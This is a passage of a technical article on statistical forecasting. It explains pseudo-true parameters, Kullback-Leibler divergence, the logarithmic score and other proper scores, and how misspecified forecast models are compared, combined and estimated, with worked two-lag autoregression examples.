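# Pseudo-true parameters and Kullback-Leibler divergence in choosing and weighting forecast models

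## Wrong models, the logarithmic score and the pseudo-true parameter

A forecast density is a probability distribution that a forecaster states for an outcome, such as next quarter's inflation, before anyone observes it. Most forecast densities come from parametric models, which are families of densities indexed by a few numbers, the parameters. A statistician uses past data to pick one member of the family. The textbook theory of this choice assumes that the family includes the distribution that generates the data. When it doesn't, the model is misspecified, or wrong.

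Statistical models are usually wrong. Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, allows that some statistician may once have written down a completely correct parametric model, but thinks it would be stupid to assume this is common. A wrong model can still be right about part of the distribution. For instance, it may give the correct average outcome under every condition but the wrong spread around it.

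A wrong model has no true parameter value, so it is unclear what its parameter estimate is estimating. If every candidate is wrong, forecasters also cannot choose the correct model. The usual answer to both problems uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a forecast density is from the true one. A model's pseudo-true parameter is the value that minimizes this divergence, and the divergence remaining at that value determines the model's rank among the candidates.

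### The logarithmic score

The log score of a forecast density f at an outcome y is log f(y), with natural logarithms throughout, and higher scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores log 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and log 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. They give it the opposite sign, as most of the recent literature does, so lower scores are better. The choice of sign makes no substantive difference, but it is easy to mix up when moving between papers.

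For a continuous outcome, f(y) is the height of a density and can exceed one, so the score can be positive. The score also depends on the units. If a statistician records inflation in percentage points instead of fractions, every density shrinks by a factor of 100 and every log score falls by about 4.6. The differences between the scores, which are used to compare models, stay the same.

Log scores add up in a convenient way. *Who has the best probabilities?*, a paper on prediction tournaments from 2025, points out that the log score gives the same total for several independent events whether a scorer treats them one by one or as a single joint event. Time series are not independent, but the same thing works with conditional densities. Any joint density for a series is the density of the first value, times the density of the second given the first, and so on; Aronowitz and Bartroff (2026),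 in *Non-asymptotic bounds for quasi-MLE, misspecified models, and dependence under group sequential sampling*, start their theory for dependent data from this product. Taking logs turns it into a sum:

log-likelihood(θ) = log f(y(1); θ) + log f(y(2) | y(1); θ) + … + log f(y(n) | y(1), …, y(n−1); θ)

Each term is the log score of a forecast made one step ahead. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a parametric model, therefore selects the parameter value with the highest total log score on the data in hand. Because the same outcomes are used to estimate θ and to score the forecasts, the maximised total overstates how well the model forecasts new data. The penalty terms in information criteria are meant to correct for this.

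### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the entropy split

Let p be the true density, f a forecast density, and E the average over outcomes Y that follow p. The KL divergence of f from p is the expected log score of the truth minus that of the forecast:

KL(p, f) = E log p(Y) − E log f(Y)

Divergence is measured here in nats, the natural-log counterpart of bits. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected log score of −0.696, the true probability has −0.673, and the divergence is 0.023 nats. *Who has the best probabilities?* interprets the divergence in terms of betting returns. A bookmaker sets odds that match the forecast, and a gambler who knows the true probability bets to maximise long-run growth. The gambler's expected log growth per bet equals the divergence, so in the rain example the gambler's bank grows by about 2.3% a bet in the long run.

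The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities coincide. Stanford's lecture *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) proves this with Jensen's inequality. Because −log is convex, the divergence, which is the average of −log(f/p) under p, is at least −log of the average of f/p under p. The average of f/p is the integral of f, which is one, so the lower bound is −log 1, or zero.

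For two normal densities with the same variance σ², the lecture derives the divergence as the squared difference in means divided by 2σ². A mean that is off by half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.125 nats. When the variances differ, the divergence depends on the order of the two densities. If the truth has standard deviation 1 and the forecast has 2, the divergence is 0.32; if the truth has 2 and the forecast 1, it is 0.81. The divergence is larger when the forecast is too narrow, because outcomes then land far out in tails where the forecast density is tiny. This asymmetry means the divergence is not strictly a distance, although much of the literature calls it one.

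Rearranging the definition gives the identity on which the whole subject rests:

−E log f(Y) = −E log p(Y) + KL(p, f)

The left side is the model's expected negative log-likelihood for one observation. The first term on the right is the entropy of the truth, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even to someone who knows p. It does not involve f, so it is the same for every model. The lecture notes *Model Selection* label it a constant and ignore it when comparing models.

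The true density p is unknown, but each model's average log score estimates E log f(Y), and subtracting one model's average from another's cancels the entropy of p. The difference therefore estimates how much closer one model is to p than the other, but log scores alone can't tell us how close either is. An average log score of −1.47 could come from a perfect model of a noisy series or a poor model of a quiet one.

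### The pseudo-true parameter

Suppose the forecast density f(y; θ) depends on a parameter θ. The pseudo-true parameter θ∗ is the value that minimises −E log f(Y; θ). Because the entropy does not depend on θ, θ∗ also minimises the KL divergence from the truth. The Stanford lecture describes the density at θ∗ as the "KL-projection" of the truth onto the model, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. *On inference in parametric survival data models* (2026) uses the name "least false parameter", which is arguably better because nothing about θ∗ has to be true.

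θ∗ is the true parameter value if the model is correct, and it is still a definite number if the model is wrong. Aronowitz and Bartroff note that a statistician cannot compute it directly, because the expectation is taken over the unknown p. The statistician can instead replace the expectation with the sample average and maximise that. This gives the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, here called the quasi-maximum likelihood estimate, which converges to θ∗ under suitable conditions.

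The feature of the true distribution that θ∗ describes depends on the model family. For a normal model, θ∗ is the true mean and variance, whatever the shape of the true distribution. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) treats the case of several variables, where the fitted means and covariances still have a clear target when the data are plainly not normal. For an exponential model, which is common for waiting times, θ∗ is one over the mean. For a Laplace model, whose density has a sharp central peak and heavier tails than the normal, the pseudo-true centre is the median. Two analysts who fit a normal and a Laplace model to the same skewed data are therefore estimating different quantities, even if both call their estimate "location".

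For time series the definitions need a conditional form. Let "past" stand for everything observed before time t. The divergence of a model at θ is then

D(θ) = E ( log p(y(t) | past) − log f(y(t) | past; θ) )

The average is over both the outcome at time t and the pasts that the true process produces. A model can therefore be badly wrong after a rare kind of past and still have a small D. The same construction appears outside forecasting in *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026), a paper on income risk, which defines its target as the parameter that minimises the expected conditional divergence, averaged over the designs under which individual income records arise.

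That paper also has to assume that the minimiser is unique, and warns that its way of writing the model does not guarantee this. If two parameter values both minimise D(θ), there is no single pseudo-true value for an estimate to approach. The series must also be stable over time. In a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, D(θ) is the same at every date. If the series drifts, the best parameter value for the first hundred observations may not be the best for the first two hundred, which is why Aronowitz and Bartroff attach the sample size to their symbol for that value.

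The term's meaning also depends on the measure of closeness. *Estimation of time series by Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2026) uses "pseudo-true value" for the minimiser of whatever distance between distributions the analyst chooses, with KL divergence and maximum likelihood as one case. Without a qualifier, the term usually means the KL version.

The divergence that remains at the pseudo-true value, D(θ∗), is a property of the model as a whole. A model's divergence gap, Δ, is its D(θ∗) minus the smallest D(θ∗) among the candidates. The best candidate therefore has Δ = 0, even if its D(θ∗) is large.

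### Where the idea came from

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence into statistics in 1951. Research on how maximum likelihood behaves under a wrong model came later and from a different starting point. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with studying the question independently. Berk worked in a Bayesian setting and mentioned the link to information theory in passing. In 1967, Huber gave very general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even though the model is wrong.

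The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike made minimizing the divergence the explicit goal in 1973. He proposed judging an estimate by the expected log-likelihood it gives to a fresh observation, which amounts to judging it by its expected KL divergence from the truth. de Leeuw (2011), in a commentary with the same title as Akaike's paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, describes the original as an "ideas paper" with heuristic derivations. The commentary also shows that Akaike's main derivation assumes the candidates are restricted versions of one large, correct model, which later users tend to forget.

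Sawa (1978), in *Information Criteria for Discriminating Among Alternative Regression Models*, built new selection procedures for regression on a loss function taken from the KL measure, and credited the framework to Akaike. White's paper then brought together for econometricians the questions of whether the estimate converges, what its limit means, whether it is approximately normal around that limit, and how to test whether the model is wrong. In the same year, White and Domowitz (1982), in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*, extended this work to dependent data, the case forecasters need.

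### An example with two lags

Suppose the truth is a series in which each value depends on the two before it:

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.3 y(t−2) + e(t)

The noise e(t) is normal with mean zero and variance 1, and independent across periods. Two forecasters each use a single lag. In model A, y(t) is normal with mean a·y(t−1) and variance s². In model B, it is normal with mean b·y(t−2) and its own variance. Both models are wrong because no values of their parameters reproduce a density that depends on both lags.

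For model A the expected negative log-likelihood is

½ log(2πs²) + V(a) / (2s²), where V(a) is the average of (y(t) − a·y(t−1))²

The best a minimises V(a), whatever the value of s². It is the coefficient from a regression of y(t) on y(t−1), which for a stationary series is the correlation between neighbouring values. The best s² is then this minimum, V. *Model Selection* gives the general result that, in a regression with normal errors, the pseudo-true coefficients are those of the best linear predictor, and the maximised log-likelihood depends on the data only through the log of the error variance. Substituting s² = V gives ½ log(2πV) + ½. The entropy of the truth is the same expression with V = 1, or 1.419 nats. Subtracting it leaves a divergence of ½ log V.

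Multiplying the equation for y(t) by y(t−1) and averaging shows that the first autocorrelation r₁ satisfies r₁ = 0.5 + 0.3r₁, so r₁ = 0.5/0.7 = 0.714. Doing the same with y(t−2) gives the second autocorrelation, r₂ = 0.5r₁ + 0.3 = 0.657. The variance of the series is 1/(1 − 0.5r₁ − 0.3r₂) = 2.244. The error variance is 2.244(1 − r₁²) for model A and 2.244(1 − r₂²) for model B. For reference, the table also includes a correct model with both lags and a model with no lags.

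| Model | Pseudo-true coefficient | Error variance | Expected log score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lags (correct) | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.000 | −1.419 | 0 |
| A: lag 1 only | 0.714 | 1.099 | −1.466 | 0.047 |
| B: lag 2 only | 0.657 | 1.275 | −1.540 | 0.121 |
| No lags | none | 2.244 | −1.823 | 0.404 |

If A and B are the only candidates, A is better and the gap for B is Δ = 0.074 nats per observation. On a geometric average, A gives the realised outcome a density about 7.7% higher than B does. That difference is hard to notice in any single forecast, but over 100 observations it adds up to an expected 7.4 nats, a likelihood ratio of well over a thousand to one. The gap is small compared with the one in the no-lag row, because either lag alone recovers most of the predictive information in past values.

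Model A's coefficient on y(t−1) is 0.714, while the true coefficient is 0.5, and more data will not remove the difference. Because model A omits y(t−2), y(t−1) serves partly as a proxy for it, which raises the coefficient to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.714 = 0.714. Forcing the true value of 0.5 into model A would make its forecasts worse, raising the error variance to 1.202 and nearly doubling the divergence, to 0.092 nats. The right value depends on the use. Forecasting from one lag requires 0.714, but model A would mislead someone who wants to know how y(t) responds when y(t−1) changes and y(t−2) stays fixed, because the coefficient for that response is 0.5.

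Because everything in the example is normal, the distribution of y(t) given only y(t−1) is exactly normal with mean 0.714 y(t−1) and variance 1.099. Model A at its pseudo-true values is therefore the correct density for a forecaster who knows only y(t−1), and its divergence of 0.047 nats measures the information that the second lag adds to the first. Real models are seldom wrong in this way. They may have the wrong shape of distribution or miss a change in the process, and then they can't be interpreted as the correct density given less data.

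### Kinds of candidate set, and choosing versus weighting

The relationship between candidate models affects what a comparison can show. The standard classification, from the econometrician Quang Vuong, divides pairs of models into nested, overlapping and non-nested. His *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) derives separate tests for each type of pair to assess whether the two models are equally close to the truth.

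Two models are nested when one family contains the other. Model A is nested in the model with both lags because setting the second coefficient to zero gives Model A. The larger model's leftover divergence can never exceed the smaller one's, because the larger family includes the smaller one's best density. Leftover divergence alone is therefore never a reason to prefer the smaller model. Any such reason must come from the error in estimating the extra parameters, which the pseudo-true values do not reflect.

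Two models are strictly non-nested when they have no density in common, as with a normal and a Laplace family. They overlap when they share some densities and neither contains the other. A and B overlap, though many applied researchers would call them non-nested, because each becomes the no-lag model when its coefficient is zero. Liao and Shi (2020), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models*, treat overlap as the hard case for testing, and changing the true coefficients in the example suggests why. If both were 0.4, A and B would each have a pseudo-true coefficient of 0.667 and their divergences would be equal, but their best densities would differ (a distinct tie). If both were zero, the models would also tie, but their best densities would be the same (an identical tie). In the second case the log-likelihoods differ only through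 estimation error, and the usual large-sample approximation for their difference no longer holds.

A forecaster with several candidate models can select one and use its density alone, or weight them by combining their densities. The simplest combination is a linear pool, which for A and B is w·f_A + (1 − w)·f_B, with a weight w between zero and one. Because the logarithm is concave, the pool's log score at every outcome is at least the weighted average of the two models' scores. With equal weights, the pool's divergence is therefore at most 0.084 nats, the average of the two models' divergences, 0.047 and 0.121.

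That bound is still worse than using A alone, but some pool does better than A. Shifting a small weight from A to B changes the expected log score by roughly that weight times the average of f_B/f_A − 1 under the truth. In the example, f_B/f_A averages about 1.25, so a small weight on B raises the expected score even though B is clearly the worse model. The two models' errors have a correlation of only about 0.75, and B's density is often higher than A's when A's forecast is far off. The gap Δ therefore ranks the models when each is used alone, and a positive gap is not by itself a reason to give the worse model zero weight.

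## Arguments for and against the smallest divergence as the target

When all the candidate models are wrong, forecasters can rank them by KL divergence, by the squared error of their means, or by how well they describe rare losses. The simplest argument for the divergence is that it equals the expected log score lost by forecasting with the model instead of the true distribution, so anyone who judges forecasts by log score should want it to be small. Maximum likelihood estimates also approach the parameter values that minimize the divergence as the sample grows, so standard software already estimates these values.

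Neither point is a strong argument on its own, because the definition matters only to people who already accept the log score, and an analyst can fit a model by maximising the average of some other score instead. The case for the target therefore depends on what is special about the log score.

### Proper and local scores

A score is proper if forecasters who believe p cannot expect to do better by stating anything else. Write S(f, y) for the score of forecast f at outcome y, with higher scores better. Propriety means that, when Y follows p,

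E S(p, Y) ≥ E S(f, Y) for every f

and the score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when f = p. For the log score the difference between the sides is the KL divergence, so the log score is strictly proper. Some innocent-looking scores fail the test. Suppose a forecaster earns whatever probability the forecast gave to the outcome, and believes that the chance of rain is 0.6. Stating q earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) on average, which is largest at q = 1, so the forecaster should claim to be certain of rain.

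A great many scores are proper. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that any decision problem generates a proper score, which rates a forecast by how well the action that would be best if the forecast were true turns out. Every proper score has its own divergence, the expected score of the true distribution minus that of the forecast. Yao (2019) lists several in *Bayesian Aggregation*. For the quadratic score, 2f(y) − ∫f², the divergence is the integrated squared difference between the densities. For the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), popular in weather forecasting, it is the integrated squared difference between the cumulative distribution functions.

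A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through f(y), the density at the outcome that occurred. In 1979 José Bernardo proved that the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) shows that the result holds for a finite set of outcomes provided there are more than two. Let s(q) be the score when the forecast gave probability q to what happened. For the score to be proper, the expected score, which is the sum of p(i)·s(q(i)) over outcomes i, must be highest at q = p among forecasts whose probabilities sum to one. This requires p(i)·s′(p(i)) to be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, any two of the probabilities can take any positive values that sum to less than one, so p·s′(p) must equal a constant c at every p, and s(p) is c log p plus a constant. With two outcomes, p·s′(p)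 only has to take the same value at p and 1 − p. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities, also satisfies this, so locality does not single out the log score for two-outcome forecasts such as rain or no rain.

The uniqueness also depends on reading "local" strictly. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) lets the score depend on the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome too, which admits other proper scores, including the Hyvärinen score. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that such scores have a practical advantage, since an analyst can compute them without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to one.

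Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for local scores on the grounds that non-local scores can reward a forecast for its shape even when it gave almost no probability to what happened. In one of Du's examples, two forecasts have the same two-humped density, but one is shifted. If the outcome falls between the humps of one forecast, that forecast can still get the better CRPS because its median is also there.

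Du also shows that converting forecasts from one variable to another can change their CRPS ranking. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed. In Du's example, one forecast has the better CRPS when the observed speed is below 11.5, but when both forecasts are converted to power, it has the better CRPS up to a speed of 11.935. Between those speeds, the ranking depends on whether the forecasts are for speed or power. This can't happen with the log score, because the conversion shifts both forecasts' scores by the same amount.

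These are decent arguments for looking at the log score, but Du concludes only that evaluations should always include it. Yao recommends it in general, because it is local and KL divergence is easy to interpret, but adds that the choice should depend on the application. An electricity supplier may well lose less when a forecast is slightly off than when it is far off, and a strictly local score does not reward probability placed close to the outcome.

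The log score is also very sensitive to small probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Reinhard Selten's 1998 criticism of the score for this sensitivity and for having no lower bound. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens scores minus infinity. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and the forecast puts it at 1 in 100,000, the divergence is 0.0036 nats, the same as for a forecast of 50% when the true chance is 54.25%. Under the Brier score, the first error is nearly two thousand times smaller than the second. An insurer who relied on the forecast to cover the rare event would set the premium at a hundredth of its fair level, and so might find the log score's treatment about right, but someone who only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella would not.

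Another argument for the divergence does not rely on locality. Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities of any event under f and p differ by at most √(KL/2). So if a decision's losses lie between 0 and 1, acting on f instead of p raises the expected loss by at most √(2·KL). A small enough divergence therefore limits the added loss for every user whose losses are bounded, whatever their decision. But the guarantee is weak at the divergences real models have. For model A in the two-lag example, with a divergence of 0.047 nats, the bound is 0.31, almost a third of the range of losses. A bound of 0.05 would require a divergence of about 0.001. The bound also doesn't show which of two wrong models serves a particular user better.

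### When proper scores disagree

The choice of score matters much less when the models are correct. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all proper scores rank two forecasts the same way if both models are correct for the information they use, neither has estimation error, and one forecaster's information includes the other's. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that disagreement between scores persists even with infinite data, and they see no alternative to picking a score that suits the application.

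The forecast with the smaller KL divergence can have the larger expected squared error. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1), a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1. A wide forecast, N(0, 4), has the right mean but twice the right standard deviation, while a shifted forecast, N(0.7, 1), has the right standard deviation but the wrong mean. The shifted forecast has the smaller KL divergence, 0.7²/2 = 0.245 nats, compared with log 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.318 for the wide one. But the expected squared error of its mean is 1 + 0.7² = 1.49, compared with 1.00 for the wide forecast.

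| Measure (lower is better) | Wide, N(0, 4) | Shifted, N(0.7, 1) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.318 | 0.245 | Shifted |
| Quadratic score's divergence | 0.0663 | 0.0650 | Shifted, barely |
| CRPS divergence | 0.092 | 0.135 | Wide |
| Squared error of the mean | 1.00 | 1.49 | Wide |

The last row is a valid comparison of the two densities, even though squared error is a score for point forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that such a loss becomes a proper score when applied to the mean of the forecast density. It isn't strictly proper, since any density with the right mean does equally well, but CRPS is strictly proper and also ranks the wide forecast ahead. Which forecast is more useful depends on the user. Someone who needs only a central estimate is better served by the wide one. Someone who relies on 90% intervals could reasonably dislike both, because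 those intervals contain the outcome 99.9% of the time with the wide forecast and 82% of the time with the shifted one.

The same problem can arise when forecasts are wrong only in their spread. Du compares a normal forecast that is too wide by some factor with one that is too narrow by the same factor. The narrow one has the larger KL divergence, for the reason given earlier. But if the true standard deviation is 1 and the forecasts have standard deviations of 2 and ½, the narrow forecast has exactly half the CRPS divergence of the wide one (0.046 against 0.092).

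The pseudo-true parameter also depends on the score. Patton gives an example where y equals x² plus noise and the forecaster fits a straight line. The true conditional mean minimises all of Patton's losses, but they weight errors at high and low forecasts differently. When x is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, Patton's formula gives a best slope of 2 under squared error, 1 under a loss that puts more weight on low forecasts, and 4 under one that puts more weight on high forecasts. If the model were correct, all of these losses would lead to the same parameters.

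The problem also arises with real forecasts. Patton found that the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US inflation beat a survey of professional forecasters under squared error, and the professionals beat a survey of households. The ranking changed under losses that penalise over-prediction or under-prediction more heavily, though the true mean minimises those losses too. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends choosing the score before anyone inspects the data and telling the forecasters what it is, because otherwise an evaluator can pick the score that makes their preferred forecaster win.

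Scoring rules do not always disagree about wrong models. Models A and B in the two-lag example are each the correct density given the one lag they use. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that the expected score of a forecast calibrated in this way is its entropy, so the ranking reflects how much information each forecast carries. Model A has both the smaller KL divergence and the better expected CRPS, 0.591 against 0.637. Scoring rules can disagree when forecasts are biased or have the wrong spread or shape, because the rules weigh these faults differently.

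### Fitting by the score that matters to the user

If the user cares about a particular score, the forecaster can fit each model by maximising that score's average on past data, then choose among the models by the same score. Each score has its own pseudo-true value, and this method estimates the one for the chosen score. It ought to give the best forecasts by that score, at least with plenty of data. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, examined when it does.

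Their simulations imitate daily financial returns. The forecaster uses a normal model whose variance depends on the previous day's squared return, and fits it in six ways: by the log score, by CRPS, and by four tail scores, which focus on the lowest and highest 10% and 20% of returns. A tail score works like the log score when the outcome lands in the chosen tail. Otherwise, it is the log of the total probability that the forecast gave to everything outside the tail, so the forecast's detailed shape there does not affect the score. The first fit uses 1,000 observations, and each later fit adds one more. The authors score every fit by all six measures over 5,000 further observations.

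When the model was correct, all six fits performed almost identically. The next simulated returns had more persistent volatility and Student t shocks, which have heavier tails than the normal distribution. With 3 degrees of freedom, where the tails are very heavy, the average scores were as follows (higher is better).

| Fitted by | Log score | Lowest 10% score | Highest 10% score |
|---|---|---|---|
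| Log score | −2.335 | −0.568 | −0.574 |
| CRPS | −2.452 | −0.625 | −0.654 |
| Lowest 10% score | −2.752 | −0.520 | −0.960 |
| Highest 10% score | −2.736 | −0.957 | −0.513 |

Each fit does best on the score it was fitted to, as the theory suggests. Fitting to the lower tail gains 0.048 nats per observation there, but it loses 0.417 nats on the log score and 0.386 in the upper tail, so the forecast is useful for little beyond the lower tail. When the shocks have 30 degrees of freedom, and so are close to normal, the lower-tail gain shrinks to 0.001.

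The benefit disappeared when Martin and colleagues fixed the model's mean at zero, which is the true mean, and kept the very heavy tails. In the lower tail, the fit aimed at that tail then scored −0.565, against −0.568 for the log-score fit and −0.564 for the fits aimed at the upper tail. Their explanation is that a model that cannot shift its location cannot move probability toward one tail, however the forecaster fits it. Fitting by a special score helps only if the model is wrong enough to leave room for improvement and flexible enough to achieve it, and it is hard to know beforehand whether a given model is both.

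The paper also calculates how many forecasts a standard test of equal accuracy needs to detect the gains. With very heavy tails, about 20 forecasts were enough to distinguish a lower-tail fit from an upper-tail fit. Showing that a tail fit beats the log-score fit in that tail took more than 1,500, or roughly six years of trading days. With nearly normal shocks, no reasonable number of forecasts was enough to detect the upper-tail gain.

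On 3,560 daily returns of the S&P 500 index from 2006 to 2020, the method usually helped. A GARCH model, in which volatility changes gradually from day to day, scored −0.337 in the lowest 10% of returns when fitted to that tail and −0.359 when fitted by the log score. A crude model with constant variance improved more, from −0.475 to −0.403, but it still scored worse in the tail than GARCH fitted by the log score. Replacing the crude model therefore helped more than changing the score used to fit it. Fitting by the log score did not always give the best average log score. For GARCH it gave −1.566, while a fit aimed at the 10% quantile gave −1.468. Gains were typically smaller for linear pools of the models.

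The remedy has other drawbacks. Patton warns that estimates based on the relevant loss can be so noisy that a less noisy estimate of a slightly wrong target gives better forecasts. In Patton's straight-line example, the parameters have no unique best value under one setting of the loss. A forecaster who serves several users may also have to maintain several versions of the same model, which can give conflicting forecasts of the same event.

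The log score is still a sensible default for a forecaster who publishes one density for many unknown users, because it is sensitive to the whole density and the forecaster has no single user's loss function to use instead. But a bank that has to estimate its worst losses knows which errors are expensive. If it also has years of data and a model that can adapt, it has little reason to make the smallest KL divergence its target.

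### When a decision needs something other than the pseudo-true value

Even if everyone agrees on the measure of distance, the pseudo-true value may not be what the researcher wants to know. An economist who fits a wrong model usually wants to estimate a particular quantity, such as the average effect of a training course on wages, and that quantity has a true value whether or not the model is right. White warned in 1982 that the estimate's limit may not be the parameter of interest.

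Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, examine when a decision-maker could reasonably use the pseudo-true value anyway. They remove sampling error by supposing that the researcher knows the distribution of the data, P, exactly. The model implies k equations for p unknown parameters θ, with more equations than unknowns:

Y(P) − X(P)θ = 0

When the model is wrong, the true θ leaves an error η on the right-hand side instead of zero. The pseudo-true value is the θ that minimizes a weighted sum of squares of the left-hand side, and J is that minimum. Although this is a minimum-distance problem rather than a likelihood one, J, like the leftover divergence D(θ∗), measures how badly the model fits at its best.

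Data alone can't determine the true θ here, because if η may be anything, every θ is compatible with every P. Andrews and colleagues therefore give the decision-maker prior beliefs about η. They assume these beliefs are smooth, average to zero and do not depend on X(P), and show that the weighted sum of squares then contains everything relevant to θ only if, after weighting, an error of a given overall size is equally likely to point in any direction.

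Even then, the decision-maker generally remains uncertain about θ. Beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value if the prior has thin tails, as a normal prior does, and the expected size of η shrinks toward zero. In that limit, for suitably well-behaved losses, it is optimal to treat the pseudo-true value as the truth. The authors find this a weak defence because it assumes that the model is almost right, and many economic models plainly aren't.

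The result is also fragile. If J is positive, beliefs no longer concentrate once the decision-maker gives even a tiny probability, say one in a million, to a second prior that allows errors of any size. A positive J means the data show that the model is wrong by some definite amount. As the first prior narrows around zero, it makes an error that large less and less credible, so in the limit beliefs are the same as if the decision-maker had held only the second prior. Heavy tails have a similar effect without a second prior. Under a Student t prior, beliefs about θ stay spread out around the pseudo-true value as the prior narrows, more so when J is larger.

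Andrews and colleagues do offer something constructive, an interval for θ that is valid for every prior in their class, with no limit on the size of the error. For a single parameter it is

pseudo-true value ± t × σ × √( J / (k − 1) )

The critical value t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and σ reflects how sharply the weighted sum of squares rises away from its minimum. Suppose three methods, each with unlimited data and equal weight, estimate the same effect as 1, 2 and 6. The pseudo-true value is their mean, 3, and J is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The 95% interval runs from −3.6 to 9.6. If the estimates were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, it would run from 2.75 to 3.25. This is the textbook interval for a mean, with disagreement between methods in place of sampling noise.

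A common alternative is to assume an upper limit on the size of η and report every θ consistent with that limit. The paper shows that this set shrinks as the fit gets worse. With a limit of 14 on the weighted sum of squares, the estimates 1, 2 and 6 would leave only the value 3, while the three close estimates would leave every value from 0.84 to 5.16. The paper's own interval widens as the estimates disagree more, which seems more sensible.

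The interval's 95% coverage is an average over the prior, however. Before seeing the data, people whose beliefs belong to the class expect the interval to contain the true value with 95% probability, but for any particular P and θ it either does or doesn't. The interval also relies heavily on errors being equally likely in every direction. If all three methods share the same bias, they agree perfectly, J is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single wrong value. Maximum likelihood does not help, because its first-order conditions give exactly as many equations as parameters, so there is no disagreement to measure.

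This problem is more serious for causal parameters than for forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, a government sets a subsidy for some treatment, and the best subsidy equals the treatment's average effect θ. If the government uses the pseudo-true value instead, its loss is the squared difference between that value and θ, and no amount of further data of the same kind reveals that difference. A forecaster usually needs only the density that the parameter produces, which can be scored directly against later outcomes. In the two-lag example, a run of new observations would confirm that model A forecasts better with its pseudo-true coefficient than with the true one.

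That protection applies only when the forecaster's task matches the one that defined the pseudo-true value. A value that is best one step ahead may not be best at a longer horizon. Forecasts for conditions outside past experience are vulnerable in much the same way as causal estimates. Another example from the same paper uses a logit model, a standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, fitted at several observed values of a predictor, to find the probabilities at two unobserved values. The pseudo-true curve is the closest fit where there are data, but a good forecasting record there can't show whether the true curve bends elsewhere.

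## Theorems on one model: what its estimates converge to

Forecasters can only estimate the pseudo-true parameter θ∗ from a finite sample. For a single wrong model, the theory covers whether the maximum likelihood estimate approaches θ∗ as the sample grows, and how far from θ∗ it is likely to be at a given sample size. The convergence result carries over almost unchanged from the textbook theory of correct models, but the usual standard errors and the widths of Bayesian posteriors do not.

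### Why the estimate converges

Let L(θ) be the model's expected log score at θ, and Lₙ(θ) its average log score over n observations. The estimate maximises Lₙ, and θ∗ maximises L. In the Stanford lecture's short argument for convergence, Lₙ(θ) approaches L(θ) by the law of large numbers, so the estimate should approach θ∗.

The lecture presents this as a heuristic, because the law of large numbers applies to one value of θ at a time. Lₙ can be close to L at any fixed θ and still have a tall spike elsewhere, at a location that changes with the sample. Suppose that, in the model, each observation comes with equal probability from N(0, 1) or from a second normal density with unknown mean and variance. If the second mean is set equal to the first observation and the second variance shrinks toward zero, the density at that observation grows without limit. Every other observation keeps at least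 half its N(0, 1) density, so the likelihood has no maximum at any sample size. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, points out that the global maximiser can be useless in problems where a local maximiser works very well.

The proof needs uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between Lₙ and L over all θ shrinks to zero. If the maximum of L is unique, and L does not approach L(θ∗) at the edges of the parameter set, then outside any small neighbourhood of θ∗, L is below L(θ∗) by at least some δ > 0. Once the largest gap is less than δ/2, Lₙ(θ∗) is above L(θ∗) − δ/2, and outside the neighbourhood Lₙ is below L(θ∗) − δ/2. The maximiser of Lₙ must then lie inside the neighbourhood. Since the neighbourhood can be as small as we like, the estimate converges to θ∗, whether or not the model is correct.

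The usual way to prove uniform convergence is to cover the parameter set with finitely many small balls, within which the log density varies little on average, and apply the law of large numbers once per ball. *The Three-Dimensional Decomposition of Volatility Memory* (2025) lists conditions under which this works for time series: the parameter set is closed and bounded; the log density is continuous in θ, and its largest absolute value over all θ has a finite expectation; the series is stationary, and the dependence between its past and its distant future fades exponentially; and L has a single maximiser.

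Weaker conditions are also sufficient. Huber's 1967 theorem, as White notes, builds on Abraham Wald's earlier proof for correct models. Wald's approach does not require Lₙ to be close to L everywhere, only to stay below L(θ∗) at parameter values far from θ∗. The parameter set need not be bounded either, a case that Newey and McFadden treat separately in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*. For example, if the log-likelihood is concave, it cannot have a separate peak far from θ∗, and convergence at each θ is enough. In model A of the two-lag example, which forecasts y(t) from y(t−1) alone, the log-likelihood is concave in the coefficient for any given error variance.

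### When the conditions fail

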